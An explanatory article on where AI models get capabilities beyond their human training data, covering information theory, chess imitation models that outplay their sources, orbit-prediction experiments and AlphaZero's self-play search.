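# Where a model that surpasses its human training data gets its information

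## What it means for a model to know more than its training text

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of its abilities come from text that people wrote. Its developers first train it on a corpus, a body of human-made text or records such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. One would expect the corpus to limit what the model can know, since no page contains the proof of a theorem nobody has proved or the depth of a lake nobody has measured.

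AI systems have still gone beyond the human record. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. Anything such a system has beyond the record either came from outside, such as from a measuring instrument or a person who answered a question, or was worked out from what the system already had. A system could work out the theorem, since a proof follows from axioms printed in textbooks, but it would need outside information about the lake.

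### How developers train a language model

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, pieces of text that average about 0.8 of an English word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token the writer used would get slightly more probability next time. The penalty at each position is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is one bit if the probability was one in two, and ten bits if it was one in 1,024. To lower the average penalty over trillions of tokens, a model has to learn grammar, many facts, and some of the reasoning that makes one sentence follow from another. The model at the end of this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called the base model.

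In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of copying a writer. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters or from a second model that imitates them. Some tasks are verifiable, meaning that a procedure called a verifier can check the answer and supply the score. A verifier can be a game's rules, a test suite for software or a proof checker.

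Distillation trains a model to directly give answers that a slower process or a larger model produced. The slower process often includes search, which means trying many continuations or candidate answers before choosing one. OpenAI's o1 model works through a long series of steps before it answers. The writer gwern, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), argued that much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for the next model. When o1 eventually reaches the right answer, developers can remove the dead ends and train its successor on the cleaned-up reasoning. The successor then reaches such answers faster, and it may have learned no new facts about the world in the process.

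### The data processing inequality

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, includes a theorem that seems at first to rule out such improvement. Let W stand for the facts in question, X for the training text, and Y for anything that someone computes from X, a finished model included. The entropy H(W) measures the uncertainty about W in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(W|X) is the uncertainty that remains after reading X. The difference between them is the mutual information,

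I(X;W) = H(W) − H(W|X),

the number of bits by which X reduces the uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

The data processing inequality holds whenever Y depends on W only through X, even if the processing takes a long time or includes random choices. The information that X and Y jointly carry about W equals both I(X;W) + I(Y;W|X) and I(Y;W) + I(X;W|Y). Since Y depends on W only through X, I(Y;W|X) is zero, and I(X;W|Y) cannot be negative, so I(Y;W) cannot exceed I(X;W).

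Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. The report gives about 0.53 bits of information about the result. A thousand copies of the report, or a thousand essays by a model trained on it, together give no more. A second witness, equally reliable and with independent errors, raises the total to about 0.74 bits, because that witness observed the coin separately.

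The theorem therefore implies that a model cannot learn the depth of the unsounded lake by rereading its corpus, or by writing new text and training on that. The theorem no longer applies if the model gains a new connection to the world, because its information then doesn't all pass through X. Even without one, a model can know more than any one writer, since X is the whole corpus and pools what many people knew. A model may also be below the limit the theorem sets. After one pass through the corpus, it may have captured only a fraction of what the text implies about W, and further processing of the same text can recover more.

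### What a Sudoku's solution adds to its clues

Sudoku shows a larger gap in the theorem. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with a few digits filled in as clues. The solver must fill the other cells so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ valid completed grids, so someone who knows only that a setter picked one at random lacks about 72.5 bits of information about which one it is. A proper puzzle has a single solution, so its clues supply all 72.5 bits. If C is the clues and S is the solution, then H(S|C) = 0, which means that by Shannon's measure the solution adds no information to the clues.

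The solver did not know the solution. With 25 clues, there are 56 empty cells and about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to put digits in them, and the solver has to find the one that fits. Shannon's measure does not count that work, because H(S|C) is the uncertainty of an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of the clues at once. Every person and every computer is a bounded learner, meaning that it has limited computing time and cannot work out everything its data imply. Later theorists have proposed measures that take this limit into account. One of these, epiplexity, estimates how much learnable structure a bounded learner can extract from data.

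Derived information already follows from the rules or data at hand but takes computation to find, like the solution to a Sudoku. If the printer drops a clue and two solutions fit equally well, the remaining uncertainty about the solution S given the clues C, written H(S|C), is one bit. No further solving can remove it, so the solver has to ask the setter which solution is right. The setter's answer is observed information, which can only come from a measurement, a person or another source outside the system.

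A program can solve a million Sudokus by trial and error, check each grid against the rules, and train a model on the results until the model can fill in most cells without trial and error. The model gains a real ability without violating the data processing inequality, because the clues and rules already determined every solution. The checker adds no information beyond what the rules imply. Other verifiers, such as a chemical assay that accepts or rejects a candidate molecule, add information observed from the world, even if the result is only yes or no.

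### "Where does improvement come from?"

*Planning in LLMs*, a post from around the end of 2023 on the online forum LessWrong, drew the same distinction in plainer words. It compared language models with AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, and considered whether a language model could also learn from scratch. Human raters could hardly rank the gibberish an untrained model produces, so the post suggested that an existing language model might rank it.

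A commenter under *Planning in LLMs* replied that the most important question about any such bootstrap is "where does improvement come from?" Either computation extracts knowledge the model already has implicitly, or the system acquires more data, in which case one should ask from whom and from where. Neither clearly applied to the post's proposal, since the judging model has no facts to pass on beyond its own, and it is not clear what slow computation the student would be distilling. The commenter expected the student to end up with a peculiar string of nonsense that happened to score well with the judge.

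Go is the special case in which the two possibilities coincide. The game tree, meaning every line of play that the rules allow, contains all there is to know about Go, and a computer can generate any part of it from the rules. Each newly explored branch is therefore both a product of computation and new data, which the commenter called "a highly convenient pun of compute=data". In the terms used above, everything in Go beyond the rules is derived information. Medicine has no such tree, and a drug's effect on patients cannot be derived from the medical literature reliably enough to skip the trial.

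Some cases fall between these poles, and one came up later in the thread. OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper V3 learned mostly from transcripts that its predecessor, V2, had produced from real recordings. The recordings supplied observed information, and the transcripts passed on the result of computation already done. The commenter doubted that several generations of such training would have produced anything much better if V2 had invented speech from nothing.

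Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful about computation alone. They conceded that the gain from it is bounded, but argued that the bound need not be low in practice and that improvement should continue as long as recognising a good output is easier than producing one. Their example was a model that learns to recover from its own mistakes in reasoning. The model starts from a valid argument, describes an error that somebody might make, and writes a version that contains it. In a separate attempt, it looks for the error and tries to repair the argument. It then grades the repair, which is easier than making it because the model can now consult the correct argument. The good repairs become training data.

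Sudoku is an even clearer example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. Filling the grid may take an hour, but checking its 27 rows, columns and boxes is quick. To improve by training on its own good outputs, a model must already produce one occasionally, and there must be a way to recognize it.

The first commenter objected that in practice, with the methods of the time, the gains from training a model on its own best outputs ran out after two or three rounds. A model that has learned to produce only outputs it rates as good soon has no basis for telling which are better. This may well have been true in 2023. The objection is weaker when an external verifier checks the outputs, because the rules of Sudoku, for example, apply to the millionth grid exactly as they did to the first, however much the solver has changed. Developers have since put far more computation into this kind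 of training. The objection still applies to a model that judges its own outputs, since its standards can drift along with its answers.

The commenter sketched a scheme that might keep going. A language model would build a large tree of arguments, find the unknown premise that most influences the conclusions, and ask a human about it. The model would train on the answer and everything that followed from it, then build a new tree. Computation alone could not answer the question, but it could identify one whose answer would let the model derive a large amount of information from a small amount of observed information.

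### How much human text there is

These distinctions began to matter in practice because developers could foresee running out of their main supply of training text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that training runs would use up the stock of high-quality text by 2024. The group, at the research institute Epoch AI, rewrote the paper in 2024 with a much larger estimate of the stock. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Multiplying these figures out gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave 510 trillion. The group then judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of the text was good enough to train on after duplicates were removed, and scaled up the estimate for that usable text because a model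 can benefit from training on the same text several times.

Epoch AI put the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can serve a model better than curated collections do, and that repeated passes over the same text reduce performance only slightly. These two findings accounted for most of the change in the estimate since 2022. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, in line with Villalobos and colleagues' median date of 2028 and 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032.

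Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later kept the estimated stock between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens and described it as plausible that developers would exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. According to Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cites a range of 2026 to 2032 for when this text will run out, the start of which has now arrived.

Epoch AI expected training to continue after the text runs out. Images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, though nobody knows how useful a token of video is to a language model. The other source is synthetic data, which a program or a model produces. By one estimate, DeepSeek-R1 generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts during reasoning training, starting from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI was cautious about such figures because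 a language model by itself can generate only what reflects the patterns it has learned, and important abilities may lie outside them. Developers can, however, use more than the model to produce the data.

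## A chess model that outplays the people it imitates

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked whether a model that learns only to copy people can surpass them, and found little earlier discussion of the question. Chess is a convenient place to test this because people and programs can be rated on the same scale.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on games from the chess website Lichess. The database held about a billion human games played between January and October 2023. Each model had 50 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, while ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 had higher caps. The models received each game as a string of characters in standard notation, such as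 "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They were not given a board, a list of rules or the players' ratings.

Zhang and colleagues rated the models by testing them against three difficulty levels of the chess engine Stockfish. They first estimated the levels' ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140, based on several hundred Lichess games against Maia bots, programs that imitate human players of a particular rating. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and it lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

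ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 when the program almost always played the model's most likely move. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues rate ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450, but even at that rating it should score about 93 per cent against the best players it learned from. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. The ratings depend on only three opponents, all versions of one engine, but that is unlikely to explain a 450-point gap.

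### Temperature and the majority vote

The results depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the choice of a move. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, the program plays it with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as the model expects a person to play it. Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the favourite's share to 66 per cent, and at 0.1 it is over 99 per cent. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 0.001, where there is practically no randomness left.

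They also proved that a perfect imitator needs a low temperature to surpass its sources. Let f₁ to f_k be the experts who produced the data, and let R(f) be the average quality of the moves that f plays. If every expert contributed equally to the data on every position, a perfect imitator f̂ plays each move with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its quality is then also an average:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

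An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the imitator is at best as good as the best expert. More data would not help, because the proof assumes an unlimited amount. The imitator has learned the experts' blunders along with their good moves, and it blunders as often as they do.

A second result shows that a low temperature gets past this limit exactly when always choosing the model's most likely move would beat the best expert. The most likely move is the one with the most support among the experts, so a low temperature works like a vote. The simplest example is a single expert who knows the best move but plays a random one 30 per cent of the time. The best move is still the expert's most common choice, so a model at low temperature plays it every time.

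A majority vote can be right more often than any single voter, even when no voter is reliable. Suppose three players each have a 60 per cent chance of finding the right move, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. This rises to 73.3 per cent with nine players and about 98 per cent with 101. Like the witnesses to the coin toss, the players together know more than any one of them, so the vote needs no information from outside the corpus.

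In real games, most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data. Only one player's move is recorded for each of these positions, so the network has to generalize from similar ones. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it can, as its internal representations tended to group positions by which side was winning.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games by ChessFormer 1000 and compared the moves it played at a temperature of 0.001 with moves it might have played at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent. The gain was uneven, exceeding five percentage points in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably for a while and then blunder at an important moment. Different players blunder in different places, so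 a vote among them removes many of the blunders.

### When the players share their mistakes

The vote works less well if the players make the same mistakes. Suppose that in half of all positions the players follow the same opening manual, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and in the other half they judge for themselves as before. Each player is still right 60 per cent of the time, but a majority of three is right only 62.4 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 66.7 per cent. Adding more players can't raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent, because they all repeat the manual's errors. If they followed the manual in every position, the majority would be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single player.

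Lowering the temperature can also make the model play worse. If 70 per cent of weak players fall into a particular trap, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 avoids it in 30 per cent of games. At a temperature near zero, the model falls into it every time.

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 did not outplay the players it was trained on because their games lacked variety. They describe a player rated 1000 as roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random errors, but they don't think a 1500 player is a 2000 player with random errors, because the stronger players mostly share the same weaknesses. To check this, they measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found less variety in the data sets with higher rating caps. This is what they would expect if their explanation were right, but the evidence comes from three models and from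 positions common enough to measure, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

According to the paper, the experiment has a more basic limit in that it demonstrates the removal of errors but gives no evidence that a model can find a solution beyond a human expert or reason abstractly in a new way. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500 before their first game. Chess programs became superhuman by other means, such as search and self-play.

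### Specialists and combined knowledge

A corpus can also include work by people who know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the vote that cancels out random errors "skill denoising". They add "skill selection", where a model takes each answer from the people who know the subject, and "skill generalization", where it combines facts from several people into an answer that none of them had.

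To study these separately, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Because the names were invented, the facts could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. Simulated experts, each with their own mixture of knowledge and error, wrote short paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs.

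In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts agreed on the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer could be the most common without a majority. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

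Skill selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On an even mixture of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 80 per cent of the text about their own field, a perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 beats them both, because it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which assumes that all experts contribute equally on every subject.

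Abreu and colleagues proved that for two experts, a and b, this kind of improvement requires

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here rₓ(a) is how well expert a answers question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x came from a, and E is the average over questions. This means that people must write more about the things they know better than others do. In the experiments, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts who kept mostly to their own topics, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it dropped when they wrote more about other topics. How closely people on the internet keep to what they know is an open question, and the answer surely differs between subjects such as tax law and nutrition.

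Skill generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs it. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but the answer is derived information that follows from combining what they wrote. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions where one expert knew both facts. They then asked it two-step questions that needed facts from different experts.

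The model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple method that always guesses a common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, in this case Galadron Abyss, before answering, it scored over 60 per cent. It had learned nearly all the single facts in every version of the test, so it lacked the ability to combine them.

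Abreu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect some success. Memorizing two-step answers requires storing every one, while combining single facts requires storing only those facts and a rule for combining them. If learning favors the simpler solution, a model should start combining facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the storage needed for the rule. The experiment used 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts. A score of 34 per cent suggests that the bias toward simplicity is weak in real networks, or that combining facts is more complex for them than the theory assumes. The taxonomy leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, where a model would acquire a skill that wasn't in the data in any form.

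### Tycho Brahe's journal

People can write down a measurement they couldn't have predicted. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a medical report. A patient becomes confused and starts to tremble, and the report then states whether the ammonia level in the patient's blood was normal or elevated. The doctor copied this from a test result, but a model predicting the word has to work it out from the patient's condition, which is harder. After training on enough reports, the model might predict such results better than the doctors could.

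The If Anyone Builds It companion page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* applies the same argument to astronomy. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, but he never found the laws behind their motion. Johannes Kepler later used his records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. The page describes a hypothetical model trained on texts from before 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal, including when the planet will appear to reverse direction. Training would reward any calculation that got the positions right, even if no one alive at the time could have done it.

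The data processing inequality allows this, because Brahe's journal contained observations of the planets as well as his own ideas, and the laws could be derived from it with enough work. For this to work, the records must be accurate enough to tell the right theory from one that is nearly right. Kepler rejected an early model with a circular orbit because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. With the cruder records of earlier astronomers, he would have had no reason to reject it. There must also be enough records to affect the training, and a few thousand positions among trillions of tokens would hardly change the average penalty. Most importantly, the law has to improve the predictions. If an old table of planetary cycles predicts the journal equally well, training won't push the model to go further.

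*If Anyone Builds It* claims only that a model can in principle surpass the people it learned from. It leaves open whether present methods are enough, and mentions in a note that models trained on planetary orbits had failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### What a model of planetary orbits learned

In the best-known of these experiments, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a simulated and much larger version of Brahe's journal (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). It covered 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded their positions every week or every six months. The model learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

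Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. They trained the model a little further on examples of the true force and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy if the model had already been using forces to predict positions, but its predictions were poor. They also ran a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the model's forces on each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led the search to Newton's formula every time, so the test was capable of finding the law.

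A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from its path alone. To supply the missing information, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true force values from each test system. The masses in a system stay the same, so the force then varies only with distance. The model still failed, as did another they trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

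They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text surely included Newton's law many times. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 moments, but did not identify it as a force. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. The test was small and all three models are now old, but the result suggests that a model won't necessarily recognize where a law applies just because the law was in its training text.

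In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found part of the explanation in how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, and added noise during training so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors. They then tested whether they could calculate various physical quantities from a weighted sum of the network's internal values.

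The results depended on how far back the model could look. With 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read off almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces less well, at about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the forces could be read off better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one with Newton's equation, but too few to fit an ellipse.

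The model with the longer context also made better predictions, because noise distorts a curve less when it is fitted to many points. This supports part of the Brahe argument, since training on positions alone led a network to ellipses, which Brahe did not know about. It did not lead the same network to a precise account of forces, and there was little reason to expect it to. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and knowing about gravity would not have improved the predictions. Training on records of planets that noticeably disturb each other's orbits might be more likely to teach a model about forces.

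Liu and colleagues got the network to represent forces precisely by limiting it to two positions, a limit they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. They also had to know about forces to look for them in the network. Some of the information that led to Newton's law in this experiment therefore came from their prior knowledge of Newton's physics.

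## AlphaZero: learning from the rules of a game alone

The ChessFormer models could play better than the people they imitated, but they learned chess entirely from human games. In 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

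DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, meaning games against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage. It started with random weights and learned only from self-play, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Programs had already used self-play in checkers and backgammon, usually with some hand-designed features. Two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned this way but reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero used a much larger network and made search part of the training.

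### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position s and the few positions before it, and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (the 361 points of the board, plus passing). The other is a value v that estimates the game's outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. While the weights are random, neither output is useful.

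Monte Carlo tree search improves on these first guesses by trying out continuations. The program builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, and runs many simulations through it. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move, and N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have followed it. The sum under the square root counts the simulations for all moves b from that position. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, while the second favors moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried.

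When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it and has the network evaluate it once. If the game has ended, the program uses the exact result from the rules instead. It then updates the averages for every move that led there, counting a good position for one player as a bad one for the other. The name "Monte Carlo" refers to the random playouts that older programs used to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero replaced those playouts with the network's estimate.

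AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then played each move with the probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ),

where τ is a temperature that works just as it did for ChessFormer. In self-play, the temperature was 1 for the first 30 moves, to make the games varied, and close to zero after that. The program also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25 per cent, so that the search might try moves the network had dismissed.

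### How a search overrules the network

Suppose Black has three plausible moves. Move A captures three white stones, move B connects two weak black groups, and move C starts a fight in another corner. The network has learned to favour captures, so it gives A a probability of 70 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, let c be 1 and let Q be 0 for any move the search has not tried. Suppose also that every line of play has a value of 0 after A, 0.5 after B and −0.2 after C.

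The first three simulations follow A because of its high probability. At that point A's score is 0.7 × √3 / 4 = 0.30 and B's is 0.2 × √3 = 0.35, so the fourth simulation tries B and finds the value of 0.5. B's score rises to 0.70, against 0.35 for A, and from then on most of the simulations follow B. After 1,600 simulations, the result is:

| Move | Network's probability | Value of the lines | Simulations | Search's probability |
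|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 55 | 3.4% |
| B | 20% | 0.5 | 1,540 | 96.3% |
| C | 10% | −0.2 | 5 | 0.3% |

In a real search, the values would differ between lines of play. Capturing the three stones might look good until a simulation reached White's best reply several moves later, which would lower A's average.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it evaluates a move by the positions that follow, where the consequences are clearer. Averaging the network's evaluations over many positions also cancels out some of its errors, but not an error it makes in all of them.

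### Training the network to predict the search

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of a game to the end. For every position, it stores the search's probabilities π and the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term moves the value estimate toward the actual result, the second moves the network's move probabilities p toward those of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. The second term is the same kind of penalty that a language model receives for each token, but with the search's probabilities in place of the token a writer used. In the example, the second term is 2.26 bits, and it would fall to 0.25 bits if the network matched the search's probabilities exactly.

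Distilling these 1,600 simulations into the network gives the next search better guesses to start from. If the network already favors B, the search can use its simulations to look further ahead, which may lead to a still better choice and a better training target. Earlier researchers had distilled a search into a network for Atari video games, but their search was fixed and did not use the trained network, so they could not repeat the step.

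At first, the search produces nothing worth distilling, because the network's values are random and nearly everything computed from them is too. But the rules still determine the true winner of each finished game, and the network can learn from these results to judge boards that are almost full. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then rely on those judgments, and the network learns to judge the earlier positions too. This way, knowledge can spread backward from the end of the game to the opening.

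AlphaGo Zero's progress in training partly resembled a human learner's. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, like a beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned which groups of stones can survive and how to build territory. But it was late to learn ladders (forced chases that can cross the whole board), which are among the first things human beginners learn. Silver and colleagues don't explain the delay. One possible reason is that a person can follow a ladder's repeating pattern to its end, while a search has to work through it move by move.

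A new network could also have been worse than the one before it, so AlphaGo Zero tested each new version against the best one so far in 400 games. The new version took over generating games only if it won more than 55 per cent of the test games.

### How strong the programs became

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. If each game had about 200 moves, the program ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the match with Lee. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialized chips, while the older version used 48.

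Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It correctly predicted 54 per cent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49 per cent for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught network became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training, so it had learned something other than an improved version of human play.

A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, this AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. When it played the network's most likely move without search, its rating was 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although nobody can measure such a small chance directly.

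Without search, the network was still only 89 points below the program that had beaten Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. The weights therefore stored much of what had been learned through self-play. Search had to work out the rest again during each game, because no network of that size could store the right answer for every position in Go.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game with almost all the same settings. AlphaZero estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. It also updated a single network continually and dropped the test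 games.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours, though 5,000 chips were generating games. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go, by 60 games to 40.

In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, using its network to choose which positions were worth examining. Stockfish judged positions with features and weights that people had worked on for years. Specialists had previously built separate programs for chess, which has around 10⁴⁷ possible positions, and shogi, which has around 10⁷¹. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general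 and strong.

Such training has since become much cheaper. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* that a project that once took a research team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, needed about 40 times less computation to train a very strong Go player from nothing.

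### What people had to supply

AlphaGo Zero received the exact rules of Go, including the legal moves in each position and the way to score a finished game. Human players usually stop when they agree on who controls each part of the board, and play on if they disagree. As Jang explained to Dwarkesh, a program can't rely on that kind of judgment, so AlphaGo Zero used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite score to any board, even one full of random moves. Without such rules, the first games would have had no reliable winners for the program to learn from.

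AlphaGo Zero's designers also built in the facts that the board is a grid and that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. AlphaZero did not use the second fact, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. Neither program received human games, a list of good openings or advice about strategy.

The learning method was a large human contribution. The designers took the network's structure from research on image recognition and tuned the search settings with an automatic procedure. To test how much the structure mattered, they trained four networks on the same self-play games. A more modern design raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and combining the move probabilities and the value estimate in one network added about another 600. Some networks could therefore learn more than others from the same games.

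Everything else in the programs was derived information, like the solution to a Sudoku, which follows from the clues. Anyone with the rules, the training program and the random numbers it used could in principle reproduce the final weights.

Board games are unusually well suited to self-play. The rules are a perfect simulator because they give the exact position after any move, and a computer can apply them millions of times cheaply. A simulator of a chemical reaction or an economy would contain errors, and a search would tend to find plans that exploit them. The rules also determine the result of a game, so no person has to judge it. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position.

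Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and a champion who plays only beginners wins every game, so in both cases the results don't show which of the player's moves were better than others. When a program plays a copy of itself, either side can win, and the opponent improves as the program does. Most tasks outside games have no opponent, so developers who want similar training for language models have to find another source of suitably difficult tasks.

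### Chess ideas that were new to grandmasters

Much of what AlphaZero worked out from the rules of chess was already known to people. During training it discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings and played them frequently. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts could be read from the network's internal values, although the network had never seen a human game.

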